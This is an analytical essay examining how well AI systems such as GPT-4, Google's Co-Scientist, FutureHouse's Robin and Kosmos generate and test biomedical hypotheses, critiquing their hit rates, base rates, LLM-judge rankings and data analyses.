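GPT-4 proposed that cimetidine would help disulfiram kill cancer cells by reducing gastric acid. Cimetidine does reduce gastric acid, but the drugs were tested on breast cells in a dish, where there was none. Several of GPT-4's other explanations also depend on organs or cells that were not in the dish. Furosemide makes the kidneys reabsorb less sodium. Acarbose lowers blood sugar by slowing starch digestion in the gut, but these cells were in a liquid that already contained glucose. Memantine protects neurons from overstimulation, and metronidazole damages DNA mostly in microbes that live without oxygen.

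GPT-4's explanation for the highest-scoring pair is also faulty. Itraconazole damages the membranes of fungi by stopping them from making ergosterol, a fat the membranes need. Human cells do not make ergosterol. GPT-4's explanation contradicted this fact, even though it correctly answered no when Abdel-Rehim and colleagues asked it directly whether mammalian cells make ergosterol.

Six of the 12 explanations, including those for both itraconazole pairs, depend on something very unlikely to happen in a dish of cells. Two of these six pairs had positive scores, compared with three of the other six. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to think a biologist could have found the hits by picking the most sensible explanations.

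The researchers checked the explanations against the literature only for the six pairs with positive scores in the second screen. They found support for three and called the other three unclear. The support was mostly earlier findings about each drug separately, such as evidence that disulfiram causes oxidative stress. Nobody measured whether oxidative stress killed the cells in this experiment. For the healthy cells, GPT-4 had just negated its explanations for the cancer cells. A revised preprint, *Scientific Hypothesis Generation by Large Language Models* (2024), called the explanations "formulaic and unconvincing" and took this to suggest that GPT-4 "knew more than it could explain". GPT-4 may instead have learned which drugs appear in cancer papers and filled in a standard sentence for each pair.

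Each of GPT-4's hypotheses combined three claims: that the drug pair is synergistic, that it spares healthy cells and that it works by a particular mechanism. The experiment tested the first, partly tested the second and did not test the third. Ross King, who led the study, told SCI that how the model arrives at a hypothesis is "a bit opaque but it doesn't matter", since the team tested the result in the laboratory. That is fair if the only question is whether a pair kills cells in a dish, but the mechanism matters for deciding which tumours might respond, what dose to give or which related drug to try. For example, someone who believed the explanation for cimetidine might test stronger acid blockers, with no good reason to expect them to work.

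### Useful hallucinations

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues present the study as a test of whether hallucinations can be useful in science. They define hallucinations as output that is not a valid inference from the training text, and argue that some hallucinations are new hypotheses that scientists can test in a laboratory. *Genesis* (2024), a paper on automating research in systems biology, makes the same argument in nearly the same words. The University of Cambridge announced that hallucinations "became a feature".

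This definition is much broader than Kalai and Vempala's, which counts only plausible falsehoods as hallucinations. Hardly any hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence follows validly from earlier texts, so Swanson's proposal about fish oil would count as a hallucination under the broad definition. Hallucinations in this sense can be useful simply because hypotheses can be useful. It would be more surprising if factual errors helped. The mistake about ergosterol is a hallucination in the narrow sense, and nothing suggests that it led GPT-4 to a pair it would otherwise have missed.

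### What random pairs would have scored

GPT-4's 42% isn't directly comparable to the synergy rates in *Effective drug combinations in breast, colon and pancreatic cancer cells* (Jaaks, Coker and colleagues, 2022), which used a much stricter definition of synergy. Jaaks and colleagues tested 2,025 pairs of cancer drugs on panels of cell lines, 125 lines in all, and found synergy in 5.2% of cases. The rate was 4.4% for breast cancer lines and 0.9% for pairs of chemotherapy drugs. They counted a pair as synergistic only if it beat Bliss independence by an eightfold gain in potency or a further 20% drop in living cells, whereas GPT-4's pairs could count with a highest-single-agent score barely above zero.

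*DeepSynergy*, which describes a program for predicting how cancer drugs combine, reports data that point in the opposite direction. The median Loewe score in its dataset, which compares a pair with an equivalent dose of either drug alone, is 4.37. The paper defines every score above zero as synergistic, so more than half of the pairs qualified, and even more would probably have passed the highest-single-agent standard, which is generally easier. By this comparison, GPT-4's 42% is worse than chance. However, the paper concentrates on scores above 30, roughly the top tenth, because strongly synergistic pairs are the attractive candidates for clinical studies.

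Neither comparison is fair, because both datasets consist of cancer drugs. Many drugs for other diseases do nothing to cancer cells, so random pairs of them would presumably do worse than random pairs of cancer drugs, though how much worse is unknown. In the first preprint, the researchers said their data could not rule out that a high share of approved drugs work additively against cancer, though they thought this unlikely. The journal article omits this caveat.

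Published hit rates vary widely with the definition and with how researchers chose the pairs:

- *A novel network based linear model for prioritization of synergistic drug combinations* reports synergy in 8 of 30 pairs picked by an algorithm (27%), using yet another score with a threshold of 5.
- *Targeted drug combination therapy design based on driver genes* reports 56% and 70% in two colon cancer lines, for combinations of two or three drugs designed around each line's mutations.
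- Two recent studies use the highest-single-agent score with different thresholds. *Lipids Metabolism Inhibition Antiproliferative Synergy with 5-Fluorouracil in Human Colorectal Cancer Model* counts anything above 0 as synergy, and *Dual targeting of PI3K and FGFR or CDK4/6 reveals synergistic responses* requires more than 10.

The most useful base rate would come from other pairings of GPT-4's own drugs. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues found that 12 of the 18 drugs that were not also controls were toxic to MCF7 cells by themselves. GPT-4 may therefore have been good at naming drugs that harm cancer cells but no better than chance at pairing them. The researchers also gave the task to Gemini and PubMedGPT, a model specialised in biomedical text. The models chose many of the same drugs but paired them differently, which fits this explanation.

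### Later tests

A larger test in 2025 used machine learning rather than a language model. Three research groups trained programs on a screen of all 496 pairs of 32 cancer compounds in pancreatic cancer cells, then predicted synergy for 1.6 million combinations. *AI-driven discovery of synergistic drug combinations against pancreatic cancer* reports that 51 of the 88 predicted pairs tested were synergistic (58%), and it counts 307 synergistic pairs altogether. If that total includes the 51, then 256 of the original 496 pairs were synergistic (52%), though no program had selected them. The 58% is much less impressive compared with that 52% than with the 5% from Jaaks and colleagues. The programs may still have done much better than chance, since a random pair from the 1.6 million could be far less likely to be synergistic than one from the original 32 compounds.

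Researchers have since moved towards multi-agent systems such as Google's Co-Scientist, which has also proposed new uses for existing drugs. Some evaluators now include the comparison with chance that the GPT-4 experiment lacked. *When AI Does Science* (2025) compared claims by KOSMOS, an autonomous research system, with null models, which show how well a claim of the same kind would do by chance. One of the claims was that the activity of two genes predicts how strongly breast cancer cells respond to radiation. The GPT-4 experiment could easily have included a null model by having the same robot test 12 pairs drawn at random from the same 19 drugs.

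## Google's Co-Scientist: leukaemia, liver fibrosis and bacterial gene transfer

Google's Co-Scientist has separate steps for criticising and ranking its hypotheses, which GPT-4 lacked when it proposed its breast cancer drug pairs in conversation. Google announced the system in February 2025 and published it in Nature on 19 May 2026, the same day as Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that also analyses experimental data. The published version runs on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced.

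Google and its academic partners tried the system on three biomedical problems: finding drugs for a type of leukaemia, finding drugs for liver scarring, and explaining how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species.

### From a research goal to a ranked list

Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes a supervisor agent that breaks a scientist's research goal into steps and hands them to six other agents, all built on Gemini:

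1. The generation agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses.
2. The proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system doesn't spend all its effort on variations of one idea.
3. The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer and criticises each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs and a simulated scientific debate decides the winner.
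5. The evolution agent refines and combines the hypotheses that rank highest. The new versions enter the tournament too.
6. The meta-review agent looks for patterns in the debates, uses them to improve the next round and writes the final proposal for the scientist.

The agents can search the web and databases such as ChEMBL (drug-like molecules) and UniProt (proteins). According to Google DeepMind, most of the computation goes into verifying hypotheses rather than producing them. This checking can catch claims that contradict known facts or have already been published, but it can't establish that an untested claim is true, because the answer isn't in any database yet.

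It also works badly for ideas whose failures were never published. If three laboratories tried a drug, saw no effect and published nothing, a search will not find those results. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both list better access to negative and unpublished results among their priorities.

### What an Elo rating measures

The tournament gives each hypothesis an Elo rating, a score that Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In the standard formula, the expected score of A against B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

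E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 1300 and B is rated 1200, then E is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the time. After each match, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 32, A gains 11.5 points for a win and drops 20.5 for a loss. Upsets therefore move ratings more than expected results do, and after enough matches the ratings settle.

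Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so no particular rating means that a hypothesis is probably true. If all 100 hypotheses in a tournament were false, one of them would still rank first.

Gemini picks the winner of each match in Co-Scientist's tournament. Google DeepMind compares the method to AlphaGo, its program that learned to beat the best human players at Go, but the rules of Go determine who wins AlphaGo's games. If Gemini tends to pick hypotheses that name a specific molecular pathway, those will rise in the ratings whether or not the pathway matters, and running more matches will only measure that bias more precisely. The evolution agent could make this worse, because it rewrites the leading hypotheses and Gemini then judges them again. A rise in ratings might mean that the ideas have improved, or only that they match Gemini's biases more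 closely.

The ranking may still correlate with truth, since a model that knows a lot of biology will often have good reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another. A laboratory could check how good those reasons are by testing some hypotheses from the top of the list and some from the bottom, without telling the experimenters which were which. Testing only the top of the list can't show whether the ranking helped.

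Google's team also asked human experts to rate the system's output on 11 research goals. The ratings averaged 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. They come from outside the system, but they are still opinions about untested proposals.

### Leukaemia drugs, old and new

Acute myeloid leukaemia is an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Co-Scientist proposed drugs and drug combinations that might work against it, mostly by repurposing, which means finding a new use for a drug developed for something else. Repurposing saves time because an approved drug has already been through safety trials. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses from both Co-Scientist and Robin as largely straightforward claims that "this drug will work for that". Such claims are easy to test, but they do little to explain why a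 drug should work.

The researchers tested candidate treatments on leukaemia cell lines. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the suggested treatments looked potentially beneficial. The release omits both the number of candidates tested and the number that failed, so readers can't calculate a hit rate from it.

A single hit rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because some candidates already had preclinical evidence against this leukaemia, from cells or animals, while others, such as KIRA6, did not. A high hit rate could come almost entirely from the drugs with earlier evidence.

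Success with KIRA6 is therefore more informative than success with a drug from the first group. KIRA6 inhibits IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with misfolded proteins. But it is a research compound rather than an approved medicine, so it lacks the safety record that makes repurposing fast.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on matching scientific claims to their evidence, argues that Co-Scientist's results should be judged by the level of claim their validation supports. For a leukaemia drug, the lowest level is that it harms cancer cells in a dish. The higher levels are that it spares healthy blood cells, works in an animal and helps a patient, and a drug can fail at each step. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, places the leukaemia results at the lowest level. It treats them as evidence for the hypotheses tested but not for clinical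 efficacy, and notes that Google's team called them an initial validation step.

### What expert selection does to the hit rate

The same review mentions that expert scientists guided the leukaemia work and decided which experiments to run first. This is sensible, since Google DeepMind advertises a system that can explore thousands of research directions and no laboratory can test thousands of drugs. But the hit rate then reflects the experts' choices as well as the system's hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question such systems raise for policymakers and funders.

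Imagine that a system proposes 40 drugs, of which 8 would work. Its own hit rate is 20%. Experts read the list and choose half of the drugs that would work and an eighth of those that wouldn't:

| | Would work | Would fail | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| Chosen and tested | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Never tested | 4 | 28 | 12.5% |

The published result would be 4 hits out of 8. The experts would have raised the hit rate from 20% to 50% without any change to the system, but they would also have discarded half of the good drugs.

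A reader can't reconstruct the first row from the test results alone. Of the 40 proposals, 4 (10%) are correct if every untested drug would fail, and 36 (90%) are correct if every untested drug would work. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the experts' judgment. If the paper doesn't report how many drugs the system proposed, the reader can't calculate the range.

Expert selection can also lower the hit rate, because experts who want a surprising paper may pass over the safest candidates. Those who want a working drug may choose candidates with earlier evidence and get more hits but less novelty. Co-Scientist also ranks its own proposals before anyone sees the list, which is another round of selection. To separate the experts' contribution from the system's, a laboratory could test a few randomly chosen proposals alongside the experts' picks. The hit rate among the random proposals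 would be an estimate of the system's own, and the difference between the two groups' hit rates would show how much the experts added.

### Liver fibrosis: three targets against two

The liver study's numbers are easier to follow, and unlike the GPT-4 drug experiment, it included a comparison with a human scientist's choices. Liver fibrosis is scarring that builds up after long-term damage from causes such as viral hepatitis or alcohol. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist for testable hypotheses about the role of epigenomic changes, which alter how cells use their genes without altering the DNA sequence. The scientists had therefore already chosen the general area to search.

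Co-Scientist suggested inhibiting three kinds of protein: histone deacetylases (HDACs), which make DNA pack more tightly; DNMT1, which attaches chemical marks to DNA; and BRD4, which helps cells read certain genes. For comparison, the study's senior author, Stanford geneticist Gary Peltz, reviewed the literature and chose two targets, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4.

The team tested the drugs on organoids, tiny liver-like structures that it grew from human stem cells. It had engineered the stem cells so that any cell producing collagen, the main material of scars, would glow. The team added each drug to the organoids together with TGFβ, a protein that triggers scarring, and measured the glow over the following days.

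| Target | Chosen by | Compounds tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs | Co-Scientist | Vorinostat | Blocked fibrosis |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | JQ1, I-BET762, ZEN-3694 | All three blocked fibrosis |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | GSK3685032 | No reduction; toxic to cells |
| EZH2 | Peltz | GSK126 | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | PFI-3 | No reduction |

Co-Scientist's hit rate was 2 out of 3 by target, or 4 out of 5 by compound. The first figure is fairer because the three BRD4 inhibitors all test the same idea. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes a simpler comparison of five drugs, three from Co-Scientist and two from Peltz, but the team tested seven compounds. The paper covers 25 drugs, including three that the laboratory already knew to be effective, while the abstract of the preprint, *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human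 Liver Fibrosis*, mentions 14. Co-Scientist's score is two out of three in both the paper and the preprint.

The result favours Co-Scientist, but only weakly. With two successful targets among five, chance alone would put both among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. One person chose the other two targets. A panel of liver specialists might have done better, or might have chosen HDACs and BRD4 themselves, since both are familiar targets for epigenetic drugs. Like the GPT-4 experiment, this one had no base rate from randomly chosen drugs.

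The organoid test may also have been unfair to Peltz. He chose EZH2 partly because inhibiting it had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models. Those results may not carry over to humans, but Guan and colleagues point out that their organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases, so a drug that works through the immune system would fail this test even if it could help patients. The team also added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment shows that they can prevent scarring as it begins. Patients usually need a drug that stops or reverses scarring that is well under way.

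Neither of Co-Scientist's two successful drug targets for liver fibrosis was new, although Nature Asia credits it with discovering new ones. A 2017 review, *BRD4 inhibition for the treatment of pathological organ fibrosis*, describes experiments in which BRD4 inhibitors suppressed scar-related genes in liver cells. One of those inhibitors was JQ1, which was also used in the Stanford experiment. A 2024 review, *BRD4*, reports that JQ1 prevented and reversed liver fibrosis in mice.

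Vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, was arguably a more novel suggestion. Guan and colleagues write that nobody had considered it as a treatment for liver fibrosis, but in the next sentence they cite earlier studies in which it made scar-forming liver cells less active in culture and reduced liver injury and fibrosis in rodents. Google DeepMind says more cautiously that one of the successful drugs had appeared in only a handful of papers on liver fibrosis. Finding a neglected drug in a huge literature is useful and resembles Swanson's work on fish oil, but Swanson found no earlier paper making the connection, whereas here there were several.

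TGFβ changed the accessibility of the DNA around 636 genes, and vorinostat cut the number of these changes by 91%. That figure, the study's most quoted, is easily misread as a reduction in scarring. Vorinostat acts directly on how cells pack their DNA, so a large effect on this measure is less surprising than it sounds. The BRD4 inhibitor reduced the changes by only 43% and still blocked fibrosis, which suggests that the measure is a poor guide to how well a drug prevents scarring.

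Co-Scientist also recommended methods for the follow-up work, including single-cell RNA sequencing and mapping which stretches of DNA were accessible, and the team used both. Peltz's laboratory would probably have considered these standard techniques anyway, but they made the hypotheses concrete enough to test, unlike the GPT-4 procedures for diamond sensors.

### How tailless viruses cross between species

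In the third test, the right answer was already known, but only from one group's unpublished data. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a capsid, which is a shell that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Bacteria carry stretches of DNA that exploit phages to spread, each of which the microbiologist José Penadés calls "a parasite of a parasite" in Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. One kind, the cf-PICI (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal island), builds its own capsids but no tails. cf-PICIs are found in different species of bacteria, even though phage tails usually attach to only a narrow range of hosts.

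Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial found that the capsids can take tails from different phages. A new tail can let a capsid enter bacteria that it could not enter with the old one. This matters for medicine because bacteria can pass on genes for antibiotic resistance by related routes.

Before publishing, the group put the question to Co-Scientist, and its main hypothesis matched their finding. Costa told the BBC that it was "a mirror of the experimental results" that had taken them several years, as Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) write that a hypothesis can take decades to test, so they avoided the wait by choosing a question they had already answered. Another strength of the design is that nobody could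 adjust the experiment to suit the hypothesis, because the experiment came first.

Penadés told the BBC that his team's results had not been published anywhere online, according to TechSpot. *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with both scientists, makes the stronger claim that the system reached the hypothesis entirely on its own.

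The objection is that much of the answer was already in print. In 2023 the same group had published a paper on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread in nature, and they gave that paper to Co-Scientist with the question. Co-Scientist still had to explain how the elements reach new species. At the time of the 2023 paper, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that capsids released from the cell can also pick up tails outside it. Someone who had read the 2023 paper and dropped the same-cell assumption would already be close to the solution.

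Penadés agreed that all the pieces had been published, but said they were in different places and the system had put them together. This is a reasonable defence. His own group knew the 2023 paper better than anyone and did not see the answer straight away. If combining published facts did not count as discovery, Swanson's work would not count either.

Both sides can be right, since most of the ingredients could have leaked without the result itself leaking. It remains unclear why Co-Scientist took the last step. It may have weighed the restriction and found the evidence for it weak, or it may have missed the restriction. The hypothesis would be the same in either case, but a system that overlooks restrictions will be right only when the experts' assumption is mistaken, and experts' assumptions about their own subject are usually sound.

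The question itself may also have helped Co-Scientist, because people who know the answer to a question tend to include the relevant facts and leave out distractions when they write it, even if they try not to. In a fairer test, someone who did not know the result would have chosen the background material.

In any case, one match doesn't show how often the system is right. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that academics from a handful of universities put questions from their own fields to the system. A striking success is more likely to reach the BBC than a failure. The significance of the match also depends on how many answers were plausible. If specialists could have listed five equally likely mechanisms, a blind guess would have been right one time in five.

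Co-Scientist did no experiments, which took up much of the roughly ten years that the researchers needed to answer and verify the question. News coverage emphasised its speed, and TechSpot contrasts those ten years with Co-Scientist's 48 hours. If Co-Scientist had produced its hypothesis at the start, the researchers could have skipped some false leads, but they would still have had to show that capsids pick up foreign tails.

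### Connecting the system to a reactor

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version of Google's Co-Scientist that also takes part in experiments. The team connected it to a semi-automated reactor that grows thin materials from hot gases. They wanted a safer way to make MXenes, sheets a few atoms thick that usually require etching with toxic chemicals. The system designed a recipe with safer ingredients, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to a known MXene. The team has not yet confirmed the material's atomic structure, so it may not be a MXene.

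TechFeed, summarising an article in The Decoder, reports that the recipe went through 25 rounds of human feedback. Counting only the final recipe gives the system one partial success in one attempt, but if each revised version counts as a hypothesis, most fell short. Both counts are accurate, but the second better reflects the effort of the people who gave the feedback. In a separate experiment, the system's recipes yielded three semiconductor films on the first attempt. This is better evidence that its initial proposals can be right, though semiconductor films may be easier to make than an MXene by a new route.

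People led the materials work and collaborated with the system in biology, while in computer science the system ran the whole process by itself. A computer science experiment can consist entirely of running code, so a failed hypothesis wastes computing time rather than weeks in a laboratory.

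## Robin, Kosmos and Claude agents: hypotheses from systems that also analyse data

In most tests of Google's Co-Scientist, people ran the experiments and analysed the results. A system that also analyses results can use them to revise its hypotheses, but its analysis can be wrong even when the experiment was sound. FutureHouse's Robin calculated that one drug had increased a cell function 7.5-fold, while a person analysing the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase.

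### From the name of a disease to a drug

Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe a set of language-model agents with separate jobs. Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses data by writing and running code. The only starting point Robin needs is the name of a disease. FutureHouse gave it dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness with few treatments, and the work went as follows:

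1. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, with a laboratory test for each.
2. An LLM judge compared these plans in pairs. The winner was to boost phagocytosis, the swallowing of debris, in the retinal pigment epithelium. This layer of cells behind the retina clears away the worn-out tips that light-sensing cells shed.
3. Crow reviewed about 400 papers on the subject, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs.
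4. Falcon wrote a report on the strengths and limitations of each drug, and the judge ranked them.
5. Scientists tested drugs from the top of the list and uploaded the measurements.
6. Finch analysed the measurements, and Robin used the results to propose a follow-up experiment and more drugs.

The judge compared 300 randomly chosen pairs out of the 435 that 30 drugs can form. The ranking came from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which is another form of the Elo formula, so it too reflects only the judge's preferences. To align the judge with people, Robin's developers asked experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug hypotheses and had another model turn the answers into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten then appeared in the experts' top ten, compared with 3.3 expected from choosing at random among the 30. But experts shown the same pair twice picked the same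 drug only 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The judge picked the same drug 88% of the time, which makes it more consistent than the experts but not necessarily more accurate.

### Two rounds of tests

The researchers tested the top five candidates as ranked, so experts did less of the selection than in Co-Scientist's leukaemia work, though expert preferences had already shaped the ranking. The five were exendin-4, fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, the compound Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA.

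The team gave each treatment to ARPE-19 cells, a line of human retinal pigment cells, and an hour later added beads that glow only in acid. A bead glows once a cell has swallowed it and moved it into an acidic digestive compartment. After three hours, a flow cytometer measured each cell's glow. Robin had recommended real photoreceptor fragments, but the team used *E. coli* beads because they were available. Pigment cells recognise photoreceptor tips through particular receptors, so a drug that makes them swallow more bacterial beads may not make them clear more photoreceptor debris.

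The hit from the first round was Y-27632, which inhibits ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. When Nature published the work in May 2026, FutureHouse also drew attention to KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm and was on the preprint's drug list.

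If these three were the only hits, the hit rate was one in five in the first round and two in ten in the second, or 20% in both. The denominators are uncertain, though. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) write in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the laboratory tested ten drugs in the first round, which would make its hit rate 10%. The drug list in the preprint contains 20 treatments if AICAR and TUDCA count as one, which fits two rounds of ten better than one of five and one of ten. Other drugs may also have had smaller effects, so both figures count only the results the researchers highlighted, which may not include every drug that beat the control.

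The team did not report testing drugs chosen at random or by retina specialists, so the base rate is missing here too. A conventional drug screen could supply it. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already searched for drugs that make these cells engulf more photoreceptor fragments, so Robin's therapeutic goal was not new either.

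Finch produced the 7.5-fold figure for ripasudil, and the preprint gives the human analyst's figure, 1.75, in parentheses. The human analyst also subtracted background glow, but this can't explain the gap, because the background was minimal and subtracting the same amount from both readings would have raised the ratio. The two analyses may have differed in which cells they counted, a choice that Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge varies between human scientists. Robin can run Finch ten times and combine the answers, which reduces random errors but not a mistake that all ten runs share. The human analysis found an effect in the same direction, so ripasudil still counts as a hit, but the size of the effect would matter a great deal to a scientist deciding whether to fund the next experiment.

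The claim that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632 is even weaker, because the team tested each drug at the highest concentration it found proposed in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues say that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure. The drug list also puts siponimod at 10 millimolar, 10,000 times the concentration of its close relative fingolimod. This is either a misprint or a dose so high that a failure would reveal little about the drug.

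### What the first round taught

Robin's second round shows what revising a hypothesis from results can achieve, and why a better hit rate is not always a sign of better ideas. Let H be the hypothesis that inhibiting ROCK makes these cells swallow more, and suppose H has a prior probability of 50%. If H is true, any given ROCK inhibitor passes the test 90% of the time, and if H is false, it passes 10% of the time. After Y-27632 passes, Bayes' rule gives

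P(H | pass) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Ripasudil's chance of passing was 50% before the first round and is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If Y-27632 had failed, it would have dropped to 18%. These numbers are invented, but in general one success makes closely related drugs more likely to succeed and leaves the chances of unrelated drugs about the same. A system can therefore raise its hit rate by proposing more drugs like the one that just worked. Any pharmacologist would do the same, often with good reason, because a related drug may be safer or already approved. But ripasudil's success is weaker evidence of Robin's insight than a hit from a new class of drug would be.

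KL001 is closer to that. Pigment cells swallow debris on a daily cycle, so changing their clock is a reasonable idea, and according to *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), nobody had proposed this mechanism before, as far as the team knows. KL001 has never been given to a human. Like KIRA6 in the leukaemia study, it is the more novel candidate and the one without a safety record.

To find out why Y-27632 worked, Robin also recommended RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, and the researchers ran the experiment. Finch's analysis showed that treated cells had three times as much RNA from ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. Such a difference would be extremely unlikely if the drug had no effect on the gene. ABCA1 belongs to the same family as ABCA4, which researchers had already linked to macular degeneration.

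That establishes a change in ABCA1, but its role is still a hypothesis. The pump might help the cells cope with what they swallow, or its activity might rise because they are swallowing more. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that any treatment that boosts phagocytosis might produce the same changes. Blocking ABCA1 and repeating the bead test would show whether Y-27632 can increase phagocytosis without it. Calling the pump a possible drug target is a sensible guess until someone connects it to the disease.

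### From a dish to a patient

The preprint's abstract describes "a novel treatment" for dry macular degeneration, a much stronger claim than a three-hour test on a cell line can support. FutureHouse later reported validation in primary human retinal cells, which are more like those in the eye but were still tested in a dish. According to Nature Asia, the researchers say the treatments need preclinical and clinical testing.

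Ripasudil has not been shown to help people with this disease. It would have to reach the back of the eye at a high enough concentration, and eye drops may not be able to deliver 100 micromolar there. A bigger uncertainty is whether boosting phagocytosis would slow sight loss. Phagocytosis works poorly in patients' cells, but that could be a consequence of the disease rather than a cause.

### Was ripasudil obvious?

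After the preprint appeared, scientists pointed to earlier work proposing ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording also looked for precedents. In Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, he says the system's value "rises and falls" on whether the hypothesis had precedents. He adds that he thinks the preprint's authors readily admit that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful.

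The authors replied that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, and that reaching the idea without their agents would have been very difficult. They also conceded that the idea was not a "move 37", a reference to a startling move AlphaGo played when it beat a Go champion. Andrew White, a co-founder of FutureHouse, welcomed the complaint that the idea was obvious in retrospect, because he took it to mean that people believed the idea.

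Parts of the hypothesis had already been published. Researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. One paper that Robin retrieved had shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in sluggish human pigment cells, so the first hit largely confirmed a published result. Robin's own contribution seems to be extending those findings to the dry form, and then to ripasudil, an approved drug of the same class. A 2022 review of treatments for retinal degeneration, *The interplay of autophagy and oxidative stress*, lists ripasudil for glaucoma and for protecting nerve fibres, and links a different drug, rapamycin, to ageing pigment cells. That fits the Robin paper's account, though a single review can't show that no specialist had thought of using ripasudil for the dry form.

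Researchers can miss a short step from known facts for years. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists understood its action on its target by 2010, and its protective effect on hearing follows from that action, but researchers found the effect only ten years later, through a large screen. If the step to ripasudil was just as short and nobody had taken it, a system that reliably takes such steps is useful even if it never surprises an expert. FutureHouse could have tested whether this step was obvious by asking retina specialists to list their own candidates before they saw Robin's, since people usually overestimate how easily they would have had a good idea once they have read it.

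### An audit of Kosmos

Several of Robin's developers later built Kosmos at Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. For up to 12 hours, it runs many analyses and literature searches in parallel and records the findings in what its developers call a world model, a shared, regularly updated store that it uses to plan the next tasks. On average, a run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Kosmos then writes reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

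Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, extracted 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement by their own analysis or to find support for it in the literature, then marked it as supported or refuted. They could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they were less likely to repeat its mistakes. If an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again. The paper gives percentages, and only one set of counts fits them:

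| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The 79.4% in the abstract mostly measures the accuracy of calculations and of claims already in the literature, rather than of hypotheses. A calculation counted as supported if an expert got the same answer, so a flaw in the dataset could have misled both the expert and the system. The interpretations were the closest to hypotheses, and eight of the 19 were wrong. With so few, their long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to four fifths. The gap in accuracy between interpretation and data analysis is probably real, since chance would produce one at least that large only about 2% of the time if the statements were independent. They may not be, because they come from only three reports.

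Mitchener and colleagues attribute the weak interpretations to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A large dataset contains thousands of differences too big to be due to chance, but most are of no interest, and a significance test doesn't show which ones explain anything. Evaluators also found that Kosmos made excessively strong claims.

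Another, simpler reason is that an interpretation typically combines a result with something from the literature and inherits the errors of both. If it needs one statement of each kind to be right, and the errors are independent, both are right 0.855 × 0.821 = 70% of the time. An accuracy of 57.9% would then mean that about 82% of the inferences from sound premises were correct. This model is rough, since a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, but it suggests that Kosmos could be nearly as good at drawing conclusions as at reading papers and still be much less accurate in its interpretations.

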